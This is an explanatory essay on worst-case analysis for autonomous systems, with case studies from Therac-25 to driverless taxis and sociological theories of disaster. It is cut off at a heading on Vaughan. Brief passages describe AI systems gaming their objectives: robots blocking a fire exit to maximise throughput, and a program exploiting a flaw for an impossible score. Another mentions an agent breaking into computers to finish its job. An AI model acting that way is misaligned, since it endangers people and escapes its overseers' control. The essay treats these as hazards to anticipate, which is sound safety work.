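# Worst-case analysis for autonomous systems, and why catastrophic failures go unforeseen

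## What is worst-case analysis, and why does autonomy make it harder?

Worst-case analysis is the practice of working out, before a system fails, how badly it could fail and what to do about it. Engineers have long applied it to chemical plants, aircraft and offshore platforms. They now also apply it to autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, automated weapons, trading software and AI agents (programs that work through multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision). Analysts list bad outcomes and the ways each could come about, and designers use the list to decide what to guard against, so much depends on how good the list is.

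### The basic terms, with a warehouse robot

A simple hypothetical robot can illustrate the vocabulary. It carries shelves of goods around a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second, picking its own route among people on foot.

A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as an injured worker or a wrecked load. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. One hazard for the robot is that it comes too close to a person, even though the person usually steps aside and no loss occurs. Similarly, a plant may release toxic material when the wind is blowing away from the town. Leveson and Thomas count the release as the hazard because engineers have some control over it but none over the wind.

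A failure mode is a way that a part or function can fail. The robot's brake may engage late or not at all, or its laser scanner may fail to detect someone standing in the aisle. Any of these can cause the hazard, but it can also occur when every part works correctly, if the designers set the safe distance too short.

The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, quoted by Fairley, Pyster and Squires in *System Safety*, defines risk as a combination of the severity of a mishap and the probability that it will occur. Some analysts multiply the two to get an expected loss. *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to risk for the offshore industry by the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, calls that an unfortunate way to see risk. The objection is especially relevant to worst-case analysis, because a very small probability can make the expected loss small even when the possible harm is very large.

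A worst-case scenario is the most severe outcome that the analyst treats as possible under stated assumptions. Those assumptions cause most of the difficulty.

### Every worst case rests on assumptions

Suppose the designers want to know the longest distance the robot could need to stop. They take its top speed, 2 metres per second, its controller's slowest reaction time, 0.2 seconds, and its deceleration when braking with a full load, 2 metres per second squared. The robot travels 0.4 metres before it starts to brake and another metre while slowing down (the square of the speed, divided by twice the deceleration), for a total of 1.4 metres. So the designers have the robot brake whenever the scanner detects a person within 2 metres, which leaves some margin. If somebody then mops the floor and the wet surface cuts the deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, the same calculation gives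 4.4 metres. The first calculation was correct, but it gave the worst case only for a dry floor.

Experts' worst cases also tend to stop at the edge of their own subject. A seismologist will describe a terrible earthquake and a meteorologist a terrible hurricane, but neither is likely to consider both happening on the same day. Environmental engineers define their worst case as the largest release of a regulated substance from the failure of a single vessel or pipe, which excludes two vessels bursting together. Computer scientists can prove how long an algorithm will take on the worst possible input because they have defined what counts as an input, but nobody has done the same for an autonomous system in a warehouse.

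Probabilities also depend on assumptions. The Norwegian guide writes the probability of an event A as P(A|K), where K is everything the analysts know or assume. Analysts often drop the K, which loses important information. Most people would put the chance of heads at one half both for an ordinary coin and for a coin they know nothing about, but they have almost no knowledge to support the second figure.

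For an autonomous system, many of the assumptions concern its operating domain, the conditions (places, weather, tasks, permissions) for which its designers built and tested it. The robot's domain might be a dry, level, well-lit floor with trained adults walking on it. The car industry calls this the "operational design domain", and the British Standards Institution's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives restrictions of environment, geography and time of day as examples. Regulators use the idea too. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain down to road type, speed limits, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone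 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Such a description is hard to write. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that the range of a single condition can be obvious while the relations between conditions are almost impossible to specify in advance. The robot may be safe at full speed or on a damp floor, but unsafe at full speed on a damp floor. They conclude that an operating domain is always an approximation of the real conditions. Even a good description leaves an enormous number of situations inside the boundary. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from the fact that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so testers have to aim for the essential ones.

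How severe a case a design must withstand (the "design-basis event") is a separate decision, and cost comes into it.

### Unlikely, ignored or unlisted

After a disaster, people tend to say that nobody could have foreseen it. They may say this when the designers listed the failure but judged it unlikely, when somebody listed it but nobody acted, or when nobody listed it. Strictly speaking, only the last kind of failure is unforeseen.

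A failure can happen even when designers were right to judge it unlikely. They might put the chance of a robot's brake and scanner failing together at 1 in 10,000 per year and give it no further thought. But the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association points out that a chance of 1 in 10,000 at one oil installation is about 1 in 100 across a hundred of them, so such an event is no great surprise. The same arithmetic applies to fleets of robots or cars. In other cases the estimate is wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A hundred aircraft flying nonstop for two weeks would log only 33,600 hours, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

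A failure that people identified but ignored differs from an unforeseen one, because the analysis worked. For example, a night-shift worker might report that the robots slide after the floor is mopped, but nobody reads the report. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) writes that company audits had identified serious risks before the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, but no intervention followed. The refinery needed someone with the authority and inclination to act on those risks, and a better method of finding hazards would not have helped.

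Engineers were already calling the unlisted failure an "unknown unknown" in the 1950s, decades before Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase famous in 2002 (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016). *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) separates events that nobody knows about from "unknown knowns", which other people know about but the analysts do not. (Its third type of surprise is the event judged negligible.) Analysts can discover unknown knowns by asking other people, but not events that nobody knows about. Until about 1960, experts believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air because their experiments had used too little gas, and asking around would not have corrected them. But if a new floor polish reflects the robot's laser and confuses its scanner, the cleaning contractor may have seen the same thing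 at another site, and the designers could find out by asking.

The sorting is less clean in practice, because it depends on how specific the list's entries are. "Robot hits worker" is on every list, and after an accident someone can always point to that line. But the entry is of little use if the collision resulted from a combination of a polished floor, a software update and a substitute cleaner. In the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, according to the Norwegian guide, a blowout was an obvious event for any risk analysis, but the combination of errors and conditions behind that one was unforeseen. A reasonable test is whether the entry was specific enough for someone to act on.

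### What autonomy changes

Every machine can fail in a way its designers judged unlikely, ignored or never listed. Autonomy makes possible failures harder to list and omissions more harmful, for four reasons.

The most obvious difficulty is speed. A person who must approve each action can catch failures that nobody listed, because people can notice that something looks odd without having predicted it. An autonomous system may act many times before anyone looks. Suppose the warehouse's ordering program misreads a decimal point as a surge in demand and places 20 orders a second. A manager who notices after five minutes has 6,000 orders to cancel. Supervision is also difficult. Leveson observes that operators who monitor automation often do the wrong thing because they are confused about the state of the system. The legal blog Inside Privacy, in its summary *International AI Safety Report 2026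 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, reports that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about AI agents in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

Robots that run the same software can all fail at once, because they share its flaws. Brakes wear out at different times on different robots, but a software flaw is in every robot from the first day. In the field's standard terms, which Khlaaf (2023) uses in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, hardware failures are random and software failures are systematic, meaning that only a design change can remove their causes. Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping dead on a given day. If the causes are independent, the chance that all 100 stop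 on the same day is 1 in 10 to the power of 400. If the cause is a shared flaw, such as a date the software cannot handle, the chance is 1 in 10,000. The average number of stopped robots per day is 0.01 in both cases, so an analyst who looks only at averages will miss the difference. Spare robots do not help with a shared flaw, because they run the same software. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts or safeguards at once, and it can happen without any part breaking. For example, Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars whose anti-theft devices disabled them on a ferry because the cars had moved with their engines off.

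Autonomous systems also face conditions their designers never saw. A robot that has encountered only standing and walking adults may not recognise a worker kneeling under a foil blanket after a fall. A human driver would probably stop for a strange shape on the floor, but the robot's response depends on how its software handles an input nobody considered. Systems that adjust themselves are also difficult to predict. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an early example, called "bursting", in industrial controllers that tune their own settings. During a long quiet spell, the controller receives too little varied information to keep its settings accurate, and they drift until the plant starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, and the controller settles down again. Designers could not predict this because it appeared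 only when the controller ran a real plant. General-purpose AI models are even harder to analyse because they may have no stated operating domain. Khlaaf argues that without one, they have too many possible uses for their risks to be tractable to assess.

The last difference is that a capable system can cause harm by doing its task well. If the robots are told to move as many shelves per hour as possible, and learn for themselves where to put the empty ones, they may discover that one patch of floor is always free and stack the shelves there, in front of the fire exit. Every part works and throughput is excellent, but the blocked exit is a hazard in Leveson and Thomas's sense, harmless until there is a fire. Similarly, Williams and Yampolskiy say that a learning program is "simply doing what was specified" when it exploits a flaw in its environment to get an impossibly high score.

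Khlaaf thinks AI developers are especially prone to miss this kind of harm because they tend to equate safety with a system doing what its makers intended. She contrasts two rules for a driverless car. The first requires it to get into the correct lane for a turn. The second forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car can obey the first rule while breaking the second, so a list of malfunctions alone would omit a crash caused this way.

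Forklifts of the same model share design flaws even when people drive them, but a hundred drivers will notice different things and compensate in different ways. Replacing the drivers with one program removes that variety.

### Accident and misuse

Nobody meant any harm in all these examples. Misuse is intentionally using a system to cause harm or for criminal purposes, according to a definition from Bengio and colleagues reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Bengio and colleagues treat malfunctions as a separate category. A thief who reprograms the robot to ram a locked door is misusing it. The distinction affects the analysis because a thief looks for weak points, while a hazard such as a wet floor exposes them only by chance. Worst-case analysis for safety is mainly concerned with accidents, though the same weakness can lead to an accident or be exploited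 for misuse.

Accidents seem to have outnumbered misuse, at least in the early records. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in 8. In two of the 8, they treated the AI itself as the malicious party. One was a video-game program that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and the other was a set of Wikipedia-editing bots that kept making competing edits. If misuse requires a person who intends harm, only six of the incidents qualify. The count dates from 2021, before chatbots and AI agents were in wide use, and the proportion may well have shifted since. Cases like the video-game program are awkward to classify because the behaviour looks like an attack. If a program breaks into a company's computers because that is the quickest way to finish its assigned job, the break-in is an accident, provided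 that nobody wanted it.

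## What did designers miss in past failures of automated systems?

Six failures of automated systems, from a radiation machine in the 1980s to driverless taxis in 2025, show how a worst-case analysis can go wrong. The designers' documents, where they survive, are the best evidence of what the designers considered. Later recollections are less reliable, because people who know the outcome exaggerate what others should have anticipated. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) lists this hindsight bias among the main limitations of accident studies.

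### Therac-25: an analysis without software errors

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer patients with radiation. Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada had one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The standard account is therefore *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which was pieced together from lawsuits and regulators' files.

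The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter absorbed much of the output. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. The basic hazard was that the strong beam might come on while the turntable was in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied on software for much of this protection.

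AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster to the combinations of faults that could cause it. AECL explicitly excluded leftover software errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. The only computer failures it considered were those caused by faulty hardware or by random disturbances such as stray alpha particles. It put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 1 in 100 billion and that of "Computer selects wrong mode" at 4 in a billion, without justifying either number.

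In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within 8 seconds. The machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error it checked for edits only at the start. The turntable moved into place for electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 in under a second. The console showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose far below the prescribed one, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first overdose, a second patient at the clinic received one in the same way and died within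 a month.

A different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. The counter went up by one on each pass through the set-up routine, but it was stored in a single byte, whose maximum value is 255. On every 256th pass it therefore returned to zero, and the software skipped the check. An operator happened to press the "set" button just as the counter returned to zero, and the patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

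Neither error was random in the way AECL's figures implied. Once Fritz Hager, the Tyler hospital's physicist, had practised typing fast enough, he could produce Malfunction 54 whenever he liked. The risk depended on how often operators quickly corrected a common typing mistake, which they did fairly often because they were experienced and most treatments used X-rays.

AECL had also adapted software from its older machines, which seemed to have a good record. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same error in the university's Therac-20. He had noticed that the machine's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. The students' unusual edits were triggering the same error, but the protective circuits kept the beam off. Because these circuits prevented accidents, the Therac-20's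 clean record was little evidence that its software was safe.

The original failure was unlisted because AECL had, unusually, left out a whole category of failures on purpose. After the summer of 1985, AECL ignored it as well. When a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose that July, AECL could not reproduce the fault. It guessed that a switch had failed, redesigned the switches and told hospitals that the new arrangement was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. A consultant and the Canadian regulator both recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one at the time.

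AECL's claim of a large improvement was itself harmful. When a patient in Yakima developed strange striped burns in December 1985, the hospital's staff considered an overdose but dismissed it, partly because of that claim. They investigated her heating pad instead. Four of the six overdoses came after AECL made the claim. The FDA eventually concluded that it could not find every way the software might fail, and insisted on hardware that would lock the turntable's position before the beam came on.

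### Ariane 5: a safe margin on a different rocket

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that engineers had looked for the type of software error that caused the accident and had found the variable responsible, though people often describe the accident as thoughtless reuse of old software.

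Ariane 5 measured its position and movement with two identical units, one active and one in reserve. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4 and included a routine that aligned the units before launch but served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

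Ariane 5's navigation software converted a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit and the conversion failed. The specification required a navigation unit to shut down after any such error. The reserve unit stopped first, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

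During the original design, engineers examined every operation that could cause an error of this kind and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three, including the one linked to horizontal velocity, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was right for Ariane 4. But the board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check it, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

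So the overflow was a listed failure that engineers had judged practically impossible. The loss of both units is harder to classify. The designers had considered that a unit might fail, which is why they installed a spare. But according to the board, they were used to dealing only with random hardware failures, where it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to a healthy one. A design error affects both units, and here the shutdown rule switched off two healthy units. The board suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates.

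The board concluded that the manufacturer could have exposed the failure by feeding a unit simulated signals for the predicted flight. Engineers had planned to include the real units in tests of the whole flight system, but in 1992 they decided to replace both with software models, partly because the test signals could not match the units' precision. The board accepted the technical arguments but thought a less precise test with the real equipment would have been better.

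### Boeing 737 MAX: the pilots were the safeguard

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was already high. If a sensor showed that the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle 5 seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

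Boeing's analysts had listed unwanted activation of MCAS as a hazard, including at full power. They rated it "major", two levels below "catastrophic", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The rating determined how much protection the design needed, and it depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Boeing assumed they would readily notice the movement, correct it at once and, if it continued, follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. US guidance allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions.

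Boeing tested pilots' response to unintended stabiliser movement in a simulator, but its testers moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. A false angle reading also disturbs the airspeed and altitude displays and sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a possible stall. The simulator pilots therefore had one problem to diagnose, while the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had several warnings at once, including one on the captain's control column that suggested the nose was too high.

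On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off electric power to the stabiliser, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched the power off, but by then the plane was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. They seem to have restored power shortly before the crash, and MCAS activated once more. The correct procedure therefore did not guarantee recovery if pilots started it late.

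Boeing had evidence against its own assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020). The committee pointed out that federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing's records gave four seconds as the typical reaction time, so the slow pilot may have been an exception, but a worst-case analysis should cover slow pilots too, particularly when the outcome is this bad. Boeing repeated the result in successive versions of an internal document but never passed it to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator.

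Staff also asked about the features that later contributed to the crashes. In December 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later a colleague told someone with a similar question that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty, which turned out to be untrue. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. Another replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot could fight the system and gradually put the plane badly out of balance.

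In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at lower speeds and raised the maximum movement of the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The company repeated its hazard assessment with pilots in a simulator and left the rating unchanged. The version of MCAS on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker had more safeguards. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick.

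The 737 MAX was mainly an ignored failure. Boeing had listed mistaken activation of MCAS, its flight-control software, as a hazard, and employees had raised questions about the single sensor and the repeated activations. Those questions did not lead to a fix, partly because of cost, training and how the company organised its work. An analyst who asked only whether MCAS could activate by mistake would have found a satisfactory entry, but the NTSB found that neither the safety assessment nor the simulator tests had considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

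### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian with no predicted path

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road, outside a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reconstructs the accident from 48 documents, including the NTSB's investigation.

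The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 39 to 45 miles per hour, so it was at least 97 metres away from her. Assuming hard braking on a dry road at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 30 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour, so this one had plenty of room to stop.

The software lost that time because it kept switching its label for the detected object between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, it could no longer use the object's earlier positions to predict a path. For some kinds of object it could instead assume a goal, such as continuing along a lane, but its designers had specified no goal for "other" objects or for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had Herzberg labeled as an "other" object in the car's lane, with no earlier positions it could use, and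 treated her as stationary.

The software labelled Herzberg a bicycle again 1.2 seconds before impact and identified an emergency. Its designers had added a one-second delay before any emergency action so that the software could check for false alarms and the car would brake violently less often. The car covered at least 17 metres during that second. When the delay ended, with 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alarm but did not brake hard, because its designers had ruled out emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable and relied on the operator instead. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to get clear.

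The operator had been looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked away from the road 23 times in the previous three minutes. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. In a finding that Appicharla reproduces, the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

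A designer could question that ordering. The software's safety in an emergency depended on a person watching an automated car for hours, on a circuit that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it had no automatic way to check that the remaining one was paying attention. Designers could have predicted that the system would sometimes run with an inattentive operator.

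Uber also knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. The company trained its operators to watch for them, and operators regularly encountered them during tests. The software's design did not account for this failure, but it was an "unknown known" in Aven's sense, and a conversation between two groups of colleagues could have identified it.

### Cruise and Waymo: when stopping is the problem

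Driverless taxis need a fallback for situations they cannot handle. The usual one is to stop, preferably at the side of the road. Two incidents in San Francisco show that this is not always safe.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, but the rule depended on the software classifying the collision correctly. It apparently made no allowance for a person under the car, which makes this a failure the designers had not listed. A human driver who had just hit someone would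 probably get out and look before moving.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at junctions around the city, injuring nobody but adding to the traffic jams. Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. By the company's account, its cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the answers came late, and cars waited in the road.

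An example with invented figures shows why this is hard to foresee. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars asks for help once during an eight-hour day and that each request takes a worker two minutes. If the requests arrive evenly, five workers can handle them. If they all arrive within ten minutes, the company needs 200. An analyst who examined one car at one dark junction would find nothing wrong. The designers missed a common-cause failure, since every car depended on the same small group of workers.

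### What the false assumptions have in common

In four of the six cases, the designers had considered something close to the failure. AECL listed the computer selecting the wrong energy, the Ariane engineers listed the variable that overflowed, Boeing listed unwanted activation of MCAS, and Waymo had a rule for dark traffic lights. They missed the cause or the surrounding conditions that made the event dangerous. Asking what else would be happening at the same moment as each of these events would have helped far more than adding new events to the lists.

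Several of the systems did harm through a feature that was meant to help. Ariane's shutdown rule suited a broken unit, Cruise's pull-over rule suited a minor crash, and Uber's delay before braking spared other road users from needless stops. Each feature was a reasonable answer to the problem its designers had in mind, but nobody seems to have asked what it would do when the system applied it to a different problem.

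The designers also assumed that users would be more alert and better informed than they were. Therac-25 operators had seen so many harmless error messages (one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days) that another one meant little to them. Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In both cases, the designers had helped make the expected response unlikely.

Six notorious failures cannot show how often such assumptions are wrong. Every design contains many assumptions, and most cause no trouble. The Ariane board remarked that reviews on a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of potential failures. The fatal assumption is easier to identify after the failure than before it. Before the Ariane launch, it concerned one of three unprotected variables in working software, and there was a documented argument for leaving that variable unprotected.

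| System | False assumption | Pattern | Unlikely, ignored or unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Testing had dealt with software errors, so only hardware faults and random disturbances mattered | Excluded a whole category; trusted software that older circuits had protected | Unlisted at first, then ignored |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | The velocity variable could not grow too large, and a spare unit would cover any failure | Reused software outside its original conditions; both units shared a flaw | Overflow judged unlikely; shared failure unlisted |
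| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Pilots would recognise the fault and correct it promptly | Relied on an ideal human response; tested one symptom without the others | Mainly ignored; the combination of alerts was unlisted |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Pedestrians would use crosswalks, and the operator would be watching | Relied on an ideal human response; knowledge did not reach the software | Unlisted in the software, though known to colleagues |
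| Cruise taxi, 2023 | Pulling over after a collision is safe | Applied a fallback to the wrong problem | Unlisted |
| Waymo taxis, 2025 | Requests for remote help would not all arrive together | One event affected the whole fleet | Single dark junction listed; citywide surge unlisted |

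## Why do organisations keep failing to foresee disasters?

In several of these failures, someone at the company already knew about the danger. Boeing's staff had asked about the single sensor, and Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. Since the 1970s, sociologists have tried to explain why organisations of capable people make so little use of what they know. They disagree about whether some disasters are impossible to foresee, and the answer affects how useful any list of worst cases can be.

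### Turner: warnings that nobody puts together

On 21 October 1966, a heap of colliery waste above the school in Aberfan, south Wales, liquefied, slid down the hill and killed 144 people, most of them children. The chairman of the National Coal Board blamed an unknown spring, but the villagers knew that a spring ran under the heap. The Ordnance Survey map also showed springs there, as McLean (2009) points out in *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*. The heaps had already slid in 1944 and 1963, and the local council had complained about "Coal Slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools".

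The British sociologist Barry Turner compared Aberfan with two other disasters in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), and developed his argument in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He thought that a disaster has an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events that contradict the organisation's beliefs about its hazards pile up, unnoticed or misunderstood. *Barry Turner* (Bills and colleagues, 2023) lists the reasons he gave: a lesser problem may distract attention from a bigger one, managers dismiss complaints from outsiders, information gets lost in complicated situations, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. Turner added that one person's error rarely causes a disaster without the resources of a large organisation behind it.

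Aberfan fits this account well. The spring was an "unknown known" to the Coal Board, and the people living below it could have told the Board about it.

But Turner relied on public inquiries, which start from a disaster and work backwards. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist with a rival theory, called accident investigations "left censored" because they examine only the systems that failed. If many Welsh waste heaps had springs beneath them and worried neighbours, those signs would not have shown which heap was about to slide. Two earlier slides at the same site were a stronger warning. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

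### Perrow: small failures that combine

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that better management cannot prevent every disaster, because some come from the structure of the technology. He was concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that are unfamiliar and hard to see, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads quickly and leaves people little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since the physics department can keep running when a dean is absent. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that small failures in one would sooner or later combine into a serious accident. He called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable,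 though he expected them to be rare.

Disasters are hard to foresee partly because failures can combine in so many ways. A plant with 1,000 parts, each of which can fail in one way, has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 41 billion sets of four. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but no analyst can check them all.

Perrow's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps supplying water to carry heat away from the reactor stopped. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water, and a tag hanging in the control room hid a light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and stuck open, so cooling water escaped, while another light suggested that the valve had closed. One gauge seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators followed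 their training and cut back the emergency cooling water. More than half the core melted. According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the accident involved four failures, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

Much of this had happened before. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at about 9% of capacity, and they found the faulty valve in time. Babcock & Wilcox engineers urged the company to warn its other customers, but it did so only after Three Mile Island. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, had separately described the same dangerous sequence in a report that reached the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April.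 Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with the company's reactors. The President's Commission on the accident concluded in 1979 that both Babcock & Wilcox and the regulator had disregarded warnings.

Hopkins (2001) argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that the accident does not fit Perrow's theory and is readily explained by management failures. The objection is serious because Hopkins also thinks the theory applies to few other accidents.

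In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow (1981) argues that the warnings before the accident went unheeded because there were so many. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and it had no reasonable system for analysing them. A Babcock & Wilcox manager who never clearly answered the engineers' memo insisted that communication had not failed and that the matter simply had low priority. Perrow agreed, and thought that only hindsight showed the priority to be wrong.

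This argument defends the manager better than the theory. If the difficulty was sorting through 2,000 reports, the accident was possible to predict but hard to pick out. The main danger also came from two events combined, a stuck valve and operators who cut back the water, and Michelson had described both.

The theory also gives no rate, so a long run without accidents cannot refute it. Turner and his co-author Nick Pidgeon, whom Bills and colleagues quote, found complexity and coupling difficult to use in analysis and doubted that the two were fully independent. Perrow himself thought most accidents were preventable, and *Accidents, Normal* excludes Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. People who borrow the theory sometimes forget this. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly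 Autonomous Technologies* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons will probably be complex and tightly coupled, which makes accidents inevitable. This may still be right about the weapons, but the report's examples include Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles, and Perrow did not count Chernobyl or Challenger as evidence for his theory.

### Vaughan: a defect that people get used to

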